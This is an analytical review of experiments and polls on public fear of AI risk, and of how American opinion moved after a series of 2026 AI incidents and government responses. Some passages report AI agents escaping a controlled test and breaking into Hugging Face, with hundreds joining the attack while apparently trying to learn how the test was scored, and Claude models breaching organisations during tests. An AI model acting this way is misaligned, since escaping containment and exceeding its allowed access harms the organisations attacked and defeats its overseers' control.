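Germany's experience gives some support to the idea that decisive action can calm people, and there is no sign that the phase-out itself caused alarm. Germans had already been worried for weeks by then, and according to the earlier calculation about risk signals, drastic action should alarm people least when they already take a hazard seriously. It was also unusually easy to see that the phase-out was working, because anyone could check whether a reactor was running, and a closed reactor can't melt down in the way people feared. An AI law that bans a dangerous product might reassure people in a similar way, but one that requires companies to test their systems more carefully would give the public little to check.

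## Experiments on messages about AI risk

A law that makes AI companies test their systems more carefully might calm people even if they can't check its results. Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing this for frontier AI. Most existing experiments vary what people read about the dangers of AI, and they suggest that a short warning makes people rate the danger slightly higher. Others ask which rules people would prefer, but those preferences don't show whether a rule would make people feel safer.

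### Headlines about catastrophe

Some critics argue that warnings about human extinction distract people from harm AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this in February, May and June 2024. The 10,800 participants were all American, except for 1,500 British participants in May.

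Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across groups.

Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. The catastrophic headlines raised the average rating for existential risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If a quarter of participants moved up one step and the rest didn't move, the average would rise by 0.25 points. On a ten-point scale, also used in June, the effect was 0.31 points and was not significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

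There was little sign that the warnings distracted people from present harms. The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause these harms by 0.18 points in February, and by a smaller, non-significant amount in June. The one result that suggested distraction came in May, when people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after adjustment (p = 0.051). In June the same comparison gave a non-significant rise of 0.11. Judging from the published p-values, these two results differ by more than chance would usually produce. The difference might be due to the British participants, or to people rating one statement of each kind in May but all of them in June. But Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and a few odd results are likely with that many tests. *Anthropomorphism in the age of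 Large Language Models* (2026) adds that warnings could still distract funders and regulators, which a survey of individuals can't show.

The University of Zurich's press release about these experiments, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, describes the texts as having amplified fears. But the article's results are about judgements of capability, likelihood and impact. The headlines also warned of a future danger, and news of a past event might affect people more.

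A longer warning may also have a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard University. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe, if AI development continues unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The attendees chose to come and were not randomly assigned, so the rise is weak evidence about the general public. People who knew less about the subject changed their answers more. The risk-signal account predicts this, because more of the information in the talk was new to them.

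### A warning and a promise in the same statement

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, came closer to testing a government response. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants read one of three invented political statements about AI and automation, or none. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised policies to protect workers. The optimistic one predicted growth and promised to promote the technology. The balanced one combined the two.

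Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. So a promise of protection didn't reduce demand for intervention when it came with a warning. This is consistent with the thermostatic model, in which demand falls once the government has acted, because participants had read only a promise.

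The pessimistic statement always contained both a warning and a promise, so the experiment can't separate their effects. For example, the warning might have raised demand by ten points while the promise lowered it by three, or the promise might have made the warning more convincing. Comparing statements with only the warning, only the promise, both, or neither would be enough to distinguish these possibilities.

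People who had been optimistic about these technologies responded more to the pessimistic statement, and pessimists responded more to the optimistic one. A message seems to have had more effect on people who didn't already believe it, although people near one end of a scale also have more room to move towards the other.

In the experiment, almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition about AI and automation, but only about 3% signed one.

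### Which warnings people find compelling

Most message tests measure intentions or preferences. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20–21 October 2025 to find out which warnings would make people act, for example by contacting their representative. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

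Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, prevents respondents from giving every message top marks.

Messages about jobs did best, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk did worst overall. The claim in the paper's abstract that existential risk came last "across all demographics" is slightly overstated, because it ranked second-worst in some groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

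A ranking doesn't show how much any message changed anyone's mind. One theme would have come last whether all 18 messages frightened people or none did. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that messages about extinction fail partly because people defend themselves against reminders of death. If so, the lowest-ranked theme could be the one that frightened people most. They also say openly that they want to mobilise the public for regulation, and a message can do that without frightening people.

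The survey tested messages about losing control of AI nine months before the Hugging Face break-in, when there was no comparable event to cite. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people respond more readily to dangers they can relate to their own lives. They note that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides involving chatbots. Searches measure only attention, and some may have come from journalists or students, but the timing suggests that a concrete harm can interest people in regulation when general warnings have not.

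The best theme for a message may also depend on the reader's politics. Abendroth-Dias's *Who, why, and when to regulate AI?* describes an experiment in which 1,310 people in the European Union and the United States read about disinformation, job losses or children's safety online. Reading about disinformation or child safety influenced conservatives' attitudes to regulation more than liberals'. Liberals already supported regulation more, so their support had less room to grow. The abstract reports no effect sizes.

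### When the government gives the warning

*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment that could test whether people take a danger more seriously when they hear about it from the government. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each spent 40 seconds looking at an invented post on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The post described either a "visible" or an "invisible" AI risk and came from one of six sources: a government, scientists, an AI company, traditional media, a popular science commentator or an AI system.

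Zhang measured fear of AI, which few experiments do, but published the data without results. The experiment may also be too small to settle the question. About 106 people saw each source, so comparing two sources would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. That is more than twice the average effect of a precaution in the mobile-phone experiments.

Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, designed an American experiment that varied the content and source of media messages about racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models. The outcome measured was support for regulation, but the abstract reports no results. In both experiments the source only describes a risk, so neither can show how people react when a government responds to it.

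### The Hugging Face incident in focus groups

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports how people reacted to hearing about a real incident. Engagious, which tests messages for campaigns, ran two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they hear a script.

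The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, which most participants hadn't heard of. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that many participants were horrified.

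This is plausible. Listeners may suspect that an executive who predicts harm has something to sell, whereas a break-in has already happened and suggests that a company can lose control of its agents. Fear of self-driving cars probably rose for a similar reason after the Tempe crash.

But Engagious didn't assign people to the two scripts at random, and it also made other changes to the script. It replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better, and it acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. Either change could have made the rest of the script more persuasive, and so could the weeks of AI news between the rounds. The groups were probably also small, and the summary doesn't include scores. A simple, fair test would randomly assign half the participants to hear the executives' warnings and half to hear the Hugging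 Face story, with everything else the same.

In July, participants supported six proposed government measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures, such as requiring a way to switch off AI in a crisis, than to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently. So people may support a rule without being afraid or expecting it to protect them much.

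### Wanting a rule and being calmed by one

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) provides the best evidence on which rules people want. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a conjoint experiment, participants compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

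People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first (roughly 56% against 44%). They also preferred government control and international rules, but these differences were only about a quarter as large. The preference for safety appeared in every country, although in China it could have been due to chance. It didn't depend on whether people were on the left or the right.

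The preference for safety rules was strongest among people who considered AI risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally. This suggests that concern leads people to want safety rules, but it doesn't show that the rules then reduce concern. They might have no effect on it, or even make people think about the risks more often.

A few surveys include direct questions about whether regulation would reassure people. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* reports that 72% of respondents in a 2024 British survey said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. As in the American poll on driverless cars, respondents were predicting how they would feel, and people can easily agree that rules would help when nobody has said what the rules are or who would enforce them.

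Two experiments are closer in design but measure something else. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) varied whether an imaginary AI project had safeguards and asked participants how much they would support the project if they believed that the AI had subjective experience. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes an experiment on governments' own use of AI for taxes, welfare and bail. It varied which problems people read about and measured their trust in government and sense of control. The restored-control account depends on that sense of control, so the same measure would be useful in an experiment on AI regulation.

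To measure whether a rule relieves fear of AI, researchers would have to describe the same danger to everyone, tell a random half that the rule is now in force, and ask both halves how afraid they are. Newer studies don't seem to be adopting this design. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026) is a trial registered in June 2026 with 1,500 planned participants. It varies which video people see about whether technology replaces workers or helps them, and fear is not one of its main outcomes.

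### An AI version of the pandemic experiment

An AI version of the pandemic experiment could vary the incident, the response and the outcome. The table sketches one possible design.

| Stage | Detail | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | What AI agents did | Copied files from one company; disabled one hospital's computers for a day; disabled computers at 100 hospitals, and patients died |
| Response | Who is in power | A Democratic president; a Republican president |
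| Response | How long the government waited | 10 days; 30 days; 60 days |
| Response | What it then did | Signed a voluntary agreement with AI companies; ordered companies to pass safety tests; ordered the system shut down |
| Outcome | Similar incidents six months later | Much rarer; about as common; much more common |

One participant might read that AI agents disabled a hospital's computers for a day, that a Republican president waited 30 days and then signed a voluntary agreement with AI companies, and that similar incidents were much rarer six months later.

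Unlike the pandemic experiment, this design names a party, because people may judge the same order differently depending on who gave it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center has already asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. The design also leaves out the option in which a government waits and then decides to do nothing. A separate set of scenarios could describe a government that still hasn't acted after 60 days, which makes more sense than a quick decision to do nothing. Another set could describe a government that acts on experts' warnings before any harm has occurred. Comparing that set with the main scenarios would test whether drastic measures alarm people more when the hazard is doubtful.

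Researchers should also ask about fear twice, once after the incident and again after the outcome, because the pandemic experiment couldn't show how people feel while they wait. Answering the first time might change people's second answer, so a random half of participants could skip the first question. Separate questions on perceived danger, approval of the president and support for stricter rules would show whether people feel safer or only think the government has done its job.

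Such an experiment would have to be large. With the same method as before, detecting a 3-percentage-point difference in the share of frightened people between two of three versions would take about 4,400 ratings per version, or 13,000 in total. If each person rated four scenarios, the experiment would need about 3,300 people, fewer than the pandemic experiment had.

Detecting a 3-point difference between Democrats and Republicans requires about four times as many ratings, or 52,000. The comparison involves four groups of ratings instead of two, which doubles the variance, and each group is half as large, which doubles it again. The researchers would need about 13,000 people who identify with one of the two parties. About 55% of American adults do, so the researchers would have to recruit about 24,000 adults or select partisans in advance. Testing whether the effect of speed differs by party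 would require a third fewer people if the researchers dropped the 30-day version and compared only 10 days with 60.

### No case count for AI

The last line of the table is the hardest to write because there is no agreed figure for AI risk comparable to "new cases" in the pandemic experiment. Participants in that experiment could easily picture new cases falling because they had seen such figures in the news for months.

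Some organisations do count AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports from the public and the press, listed 1,200 in October 2025, according to Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They explain why such a count can't measure risk. It depends on how dangerous the systems are, how much people use them, and how likely an incident is to be noticed and reported. In simplified form:

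reported incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share reported.

Suppose that after a new law, AI agents cause half as many incidents per task. Over the same period companies use agents three times as much, and the share of incidents that anyone reports doubles from 20% to 40%. The number of reported incidents then triples (3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3). The law has worked, but the public sees three times as many incidents as before. (These numbers are invented.)

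Epidemic counts have similar problems, since more testing finds more cases. But a case of a disease is a fairly clear unit, and deaths and hospital admissions provide a rough check. It is less clear what counts as one AI incident. If fifty agents break into the same company, that could be one incident or fifty, and neither number measures the damage.

Serious incidents are also so rare that chance can hide real progress. Suppose a country averages four serious incidents a year, and a new rule halves that to two. If the incidents occur independently, there is a 27% chance that the year after the rule will have at least as many as the year before. Reports can also be slow: the average delay for self-driving cars in the database was 170 days, whereas the pandemic scenarios gave the result after two weeks.

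Self-driving cars are nevertheless the best exception, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions and also records how many miles the cars drive. If collisions double while miles quadruple, the risk per mile has halved. AI agents have no unit like the mile, since one task might be booking a table and another rewriting a bank's software. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), Abraham and colleagues had to estimate use from the number of stars programmers had given to deepfake software on the website GitHub.

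Abraham and colleagues propose that panels of experts use such data to judge which of six phases a type of incident has reached. A panel might say that break-ins by AI agents had moved from "rapid expansion and unmitigated" to "endemic and mitigated", meaning that they still happen but are less harmful and less frequent relative to how much the agents are used. An experiment on AI risk messages could give participants this kind of judgment instead of a case count.

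People would have to trust the panel, though, and news outlets might not report its verdict carefully. In a 2026 blog post, the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". Researchers could therefore also vary who announces that incidents have become rarer (the president, an AI company or independent experts) and whether the opposing party disputes it. This would show how much of the large calming effect of falling cases remains when people have to decide whom to believe.

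## Polls before and after the AI incidents of 2026

There is no agreed count of AI incidents, but in the summer of 2026 Americans heard about several serious ones within weeks of each other. Pollsters were already asking about AI regularly, so we can compare opinion before and after, and it changed little. The share of Americans who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 34% in June to 39% in September. A second poll, about AI's effects on daily life, found no rise in negative views. Warnings from AI companies may have contributed as much to the five-point rise as the incidents did.

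### What the public learned, and when

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, which took place between 11 and 13 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The Straits Times reports that the agents had escaped from a controlled test and that neither company knew about the break-in at first.

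On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported this in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), adding that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems.

OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, published reports on 26 August with more details of the Hugging Face attack. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. On 9 September Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. The companies described damage to computer systems rather than to people.

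In September, warnings about the future of AI appeared alongside news of the incidents. After the Anthropic researcher quit, his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea, Landymore reports. Three days later Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

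### The Reuters/Ipsos series

Since March 2026, Reuters and Ipsos have asked Americans, "How would you describe the impact artificial intelligence (AI) is having on society today?" In May, Ipsos (2026) found that 35% called it negative. The share was 34% in both June and July, and the July poll began eight days after Hugging Face's announcement. The Straits Times report gives the August and September figures.

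| Interviews | Negative | Mixed | Positive | People interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–18 May | 35% | 54% | 10% | 1,271 |
| 18–22 June | 34% | 53% | 11% | 1,262 |
| 24–26 July | 34% | 53% | 11% | 1,248 |
| August (probably 21–24) | 36% | – | – | – |
| 17–20 September | 39% | – | 11% | 1,277 |

Reuters wrote that everyone in September who chose neither "positive" nor "negative" was unsure or gave no answer, which is probably a mistake. In the earlier polls, more than half chose "mix of positive and negative", and only about 2% skipped the question. If the options were the same in September, about 48% chose the mixed answer, and the extra negative answers came from people who would previously have chosen it rather than from people who had liked AI.

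The rise from August to September was three points. August's sample was probably about as large as the others, say 1,260 people. The margin of error on the change is then

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64/1,260 + 0.39 × 0.61/1,277) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 points. Weighting widens this slightly, so the true change could be anything from a one-point fall to a seven-point rise. Rounding adds a little more uncertainty, because 36% and 39% could be as little as two points apart or as much as four.

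The headline of one version of the Reuters story, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), makes the result sound much bigger than this, and the poll question wasn't about anxiety. Ipsos was more careful about a similar change in *Americans continue to expect extended U.S. military involvement in Iran* (2026), where it described a share that rose from 79% in July to 83% in August as "stable".

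June is a better baseline than August, because by August the public had already heard about the first incidents. From June to September the negative share rose by five points, with a margin of error of about 3.8, so the true rise was probably between 1 and 9 points. June might have been unusually low by chance, but combining it with May gives a similar rise of 4.5 points, with a range of 1 to 8. These estimates may still be too high, because September attracted attention for being the highest reading in the series, and the highest of several readings tends to be partly luck.

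So more Americans probably came to see AI's impact as negative over the summer, though it is harder to establish when. The July poll shows no immediate reaction to the break-in, and the share who called AI's impact "very negative" was 19% in May, June and July. But the comparison between June and July has the same margin of error of nearly four points, so it could easily have missed a rise of two or three points.

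If opinion rose by three points between two monthly polls of this size, the chance of getting a statistically significant result would be only about one in three. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 4,100 people in each poll. Reuters and Ipsos sometimes interview that many. In early June, they interviewed 4,531 people for the poll about job losses that Reuters reported. Repeating that poll's AI questions in September would have shown much more clearly whether opinion had changed.

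Ipsos also polled for Reuters twice in October, but the summaries in *Latest U.S. opinion polls* (2026) include no new figure for AI, so it is unclear whether the September rise lasted.

### Other repeated questions

The other long-running polls suggest that Americans became more negative about AI before the incidents. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) has asked three times whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. At the end of September it was 53%, which Quinnipiac University Poll calls "little changed".

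Part of the earlier rise came from people forming an opinion, since the share without one fell from 18% to 11%. Among people who gave an opinion, the share expecting more harm rose from 54% to 62%, and was 61% in September. By either measure, opinion shifted much more in the year before the incidents than in the six months around them.

A two-point fall doesn't rule out a small real rise. If Quinnipiac interviewed about 1,000 people each time, the margin of error on the change would be more than four points, so the result would be compatible with a real rise of two points but not five.

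The Quinnipiac and Reuters/Ipsos results conflict less than they seem to. Quinnipiac asked about daily life, and a break-in at a software company doesn't affect most people's day. Its comparison also starts in March rather than June. Opinion may have softened a little in the spring and then hardened again, which Quinnipiac would have missed.

Polls by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) may show such a dip. The share of respondents who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years fell from 42% in February and March to 39% between 16 June and 19 July. That fall could easily be chance, and it is as large as the August-to-September rise that made headlines. Almost all of the second poll took place before the public knew about the Hugging Face attack, so the incidents can't explain the fall.

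Opinion on data centres also moved before July. Ipsos found that the share of Americans opposed to building new ones rose from 41% in its May poll to 45% in June. The rise is barely statistically significant, and it came before any AI incident had made the news. Someone who had only these two polls and knew of an incident in early June might well have blamed the incident for the rise.

One survey does show a large rise over a period that includes July, but its two readings are about a year apart. According to AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), the share of adults who thought AI would do more to hurt society than to help it rose from 44% in 2025 to 52% in 2026, while the share who thought it would do more to help fell from 22% to 14%. AP-NORC interviewed 1,036 adults between 29 July and 10 August, just as Anthropic was disclosing its break-ins. The eight-point rise is too large to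 be due to chance, but Quinnipiac's figures rose by even more over a similar period that ended in March, so most of AP-NORC's rise could have come before the summer.

Bentley University and Gallup found a similar change. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Among people under 30, nearly half said so. Attitudes had improved in the previous two years (Gallup, 2026). Because this poll is annual, like Pew's question, it can't separate the effect of a break-in from that of, say, spring layoffs at technology companies.

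The Marquette Law School Poll ran a national survey in late July, shortly after Hugging Face's announcement. According to its summary, people "continue to" think AI will be bad for society, which doesn't suggest a sudden change.

### Questions asked only once

The most striking figures from September and October come from questions with no earlier results for comparison, so they can't show whether the incidents changed how people felt. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and about half of those were very concerned. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents.

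A summer of stories about rogue agents may have made people more afraid of them, even if 33% seems low. Respondents had to pick one danger, and someone very worried about both might still have considered human misuse the greater threat. The figure might also have been much lower in June.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were optimistic about AI's contribution to science. In the Politico poll that Landymore describes, 17% were "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, while 22% saw very little or no risk.

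The questions in October's ABC/Post/Ipsos poll came closest to the kind of harm that had occurred. The Pulse of NH reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems. Fewer saw a high risk of job losses (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62%), economic inequality (54%) or human extinction (33%). The summer's break-ins may not explain why hacking ranked first, because people have worried about hackers for decades and it might have ranked first in June too. The poll also followed September's White House meeting with technology leaders, so it doesn't measure a reaction to the incidents alone.

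(The figure of 73% turns up repeatedly in these polls. It is also the share who were worried about increased use of AI in June, and the share who thought in September that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The questions are different and the match is a coincidence.)

### Why opinion may have moved so little

One explanation is that most Americans were already concerned, which left limited room for that share to rise. In early June, 73% were worried about increased use of AI, compared with 68% in 2023, according to Reuters.

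This can't explain the main Reuters/Ipsos series, though. In June only 34% of respondents called AI's impact negative, so about two-thirds could still have switched to that answer. Fear of self-driving cars also rose after the Tempe crash, even though it was already high.

Existing concern could also have limited how much the incidents changed people's views. The risk-signal account predicts that people who already expected AI agents to get out of control would learn little from hearing that some had. This would apply even to people who had given the mixed answer, perhaps because they valued AI's benefits while expecting accidents. A panel survey could test this prediction by checking whether the least worried people had changed most.

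The questions may also have been too general to detect an effect from the incidents. A person asked about AI's impact on society today may think of jobs, homework and fake videos, and a break-in at a company she has never heard of changes her opinion only slightly. The "mixed" answer can also hide changes, since someone whose opinion of AI goes from mostly good to mostly bad can choose it both times. When the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll in October made people choose between good and bad for society, 57% said bad.

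The surveys near the Tianwan nuclear plant support this explanation. After Fukushima, opposition to a plant in people's own city grew far more than opposition to nuclear power in general. If a pollster had asked an equally specific question about AI in both June and September, such as whether people worry that AI agents could break into their bank or hospital, the answers might have changed much more than opinions of AI in general. No pollster seems to have done this.

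Many people may not have known about the incidents. Most participants in Engagious's August focus groups hadn't heard of the Hugging Face attack. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, but the two findings are compatible because they concern different news at different times. A plea from famous executives is also easier to follow than a technical report on a software company, and people tend to overstate how closely they follow the news.

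Low awareness can hide a strong reaction, because the change in a poll is roughly the share of people who heard the news multiplied by the change among them. In a hypothetical case where 20% of Americans had heard of the attack by late July and it led 10% of them to start calling AI's impact negative, the overall share would rise by two points, probably too small a change for the July poll to detect. By September, if the 69% who had followed the slowdown calls were the only people affected, about 7% of them would have had to change their answer to produce a five-point rise.

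The AI incidents competed with other major news for public attention. In the July poll, 49% of respondents had heard a lot about the conflict between the United States and Iran, according to Ipsos. Ipsos also reported that in late August, 47% of registered voters said the cost of living would be the most important factor in their midterm vote. Gadarian and colleagues blamed a similar amount of competing news for the weak effects of their messages in March 2020.

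The limited harm may also help explain the small public reaction. The Tempe crash killed someone and the Fukushima disaster forced people from their homes, whereas the AI incidents of 2026 mainly affected companies and their computers. On Kasperson and colleagues' account, 700 agents joining an unauthorised attack should still have alarmed people. But that reaction depends on people hearing about the attack and understanding it, and a fatal accident needs less explanation. The reaction in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how the public would respond if an AI agent caused deaths.

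The companies' warnings make it harder to tell how much of the September rise came from the incidents. The negative share rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. The detailed reports on the attack, the researcher's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown all came between those polls. If the warnings also alarmed people, the incidents account for only part of this small rise, unless something else was calming people at the same time.

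The slowdown calls might have reassured people, since a company that asks to go slower may look responsible. Some people may also have dismissed the danger because of who was describing it. In the Politico poll, 26% thought that AI leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But distrust can also keep people afraid, because a person who doesn't trust these executives has no reason to feel safer when they promise to be careful. Separating the effect of the attack from that of the resignation and the slowdown calls would have required a poll in the first days of September, after the reports on the attack but before the other two events. Ipsos interviewed people for Reuters on 28–31 August, two days after the reports came out, but its summary of that poll mentions the cost of living, the midterms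 and Iran, but not AI.

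## Polls before and after government action on AI

In mid-September, while the companies were issuing warnings, President Trump rejected calls for new rules. On 29 September he signed a voluntary accord with AI companies, and on 4 October he appointed an official to lead on the issue. Pollsters interviewed thousands of people in those weeks, but none seems to have asked the same question about fear shortly before and after any of these steps. The polls therefore can't show whether the government's response calmed or alarmed people. They do show that most Americans disapproved of the president's handling of AI and wanted more regulation.

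The table lists the main announcements and the polls closest to them.

| Announcement | Date | Legal force | Nearest poll before | Nearest poll after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order on AI | 30 October 2023 | Bound federal agencies and required some companies to report to the government | Mostly annual polls | Mostly annual polls |
| Bletchley summit declaration | 1 November 2023 | None | Mostly annual polls | Mostly annual polls |
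| Trump rejects guardrails | By 14 September 2026 | None | Reuters/Ipsos, August | Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | None | AP-NORC, 24–28 September | ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October |
| Head of the "Super Intelligence Force" named | 4 October 2026 | An appointment, not a rule | AP-NORC, 24–28 September | ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October |
| Australian hearing on the Medicare breach | 6 October 2026 | None by itself | None found | None found |

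The same polls came before and after both the accord and the appointment, so even a clear change between those polls could not be attributed to either event alone.

### Autumn 2023

President Biden's executive order required developers of the most powerful AI systems to share safety test results with the government. Two days after he issued it, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England, including those of the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. They also agreed to cooperate, but the declaration was not legally binding. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

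A few polls, including Pew's on concern and excitement, repeated the same questions before and after that autumn, but too far apart to isolate the effect of that autumn's events. Gallup describes two years of improving attitudes to AI before 2026, which probably include the months after the order. The improvement is consistent with government action reassuring people, but equally consistent with people getting used to chatbots. The German tracker mentioned earlier ran monthly through both events, though the American executive order was foreign news to Germans.

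### The president rejects guardrails

By 14 September 2026, Trump had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). The Pulse of NH reports that he has also called warnings about AI a "hoax". Refusing to act is also a government response, and in theory it could calm or alarm people.

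Several polls followed within a week, including the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, which showed a three-point rise. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports Economist/YouGov interviews from 18–21 September. The headline may well be right, but the president's remark is unlikely to be the main cause, since Amodei had called for a slowdown only two days earlier. Separating their effects would have been difficult even with a daily poll.

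The CBS News poll of 18 September found that Americans, unlike the president, wanted slower AI development. Pew's February results suggest that this disagreement wasn't new.

### The accord

Six companies signed the White House accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but companies face no legal penalty for breaking it. Five days later he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

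The accord came 75 days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in to its systems. That was slow by the standard of the pandemic experiment, where the longest delay was 60 days, and the measure was mild. The signal was also confusing, because the president had called the warnings a hoax and then created a task force on superintelligence, which gave people reasons both to relax and to worry. Trump's message about COVID-19 in Gadarian and colleagues' experiment was confusing in the same way.

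AP-NORC conducted its poll on 24–28 September, finishing the day before the accord was signed, according to Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*. The poll therefore doesn't measure reaction to the accord, although it came out on 8 October. In it, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Los Angeles Times adds that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

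If the interviews had continued into October, researchers could have made a rough comparison between people who answered before the accord and people who answered after it. AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 1,117 adults in May. If its September sample was about as large and had been split evenly before and after the accord, the margin of error on a change in the 64% figure would have been between five and six points.

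The ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, in which 57% called AI bad for society, began ten days after the signing. Two-thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 30% approved, according to The Pulse of NH. *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech report from iDNES.cz that draws on the Washington Post's coverage, gives the disapproval figure as 67%.

### Two polls with the same 67%

The president's disapproval rating was 67% both before and after the accord, but this does not show that the accord had no effect on it. If AP-NORC interviewed about 1,100 people, the margin of error on the difference between the two polls is more than three points, so sampling error alone could hide a small change.

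The larger problem is that the two pollsters get different results even when nothing has happened between their polls. In April, both asked whether people approved of how Trump was handling his job as president. AP-NORC found 67% disapproval on 16–20 April, and Ipsos found 62% about a week later. Each interviewed more than 2,500 people, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, and hardly anyone in either poll was undecided. The two firms recruit different panels and weight them differently, which may account for some of the gap.

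AP-NORC's September poll and Ipsos's October poll both found 67% disapproval of Trump's handling of AI, but disapproval could have risen, fallen or stayed the same between them, because nobody knows how the two pollsters' figures on AI compare. If AP-NORC's figures on this question also run five points higher, its 67% would correspond to 62% in an Ipsos poll, and disapproval would have risen five points by October. If AP-NORC's figures run lower instead, disapproval would have fallen.

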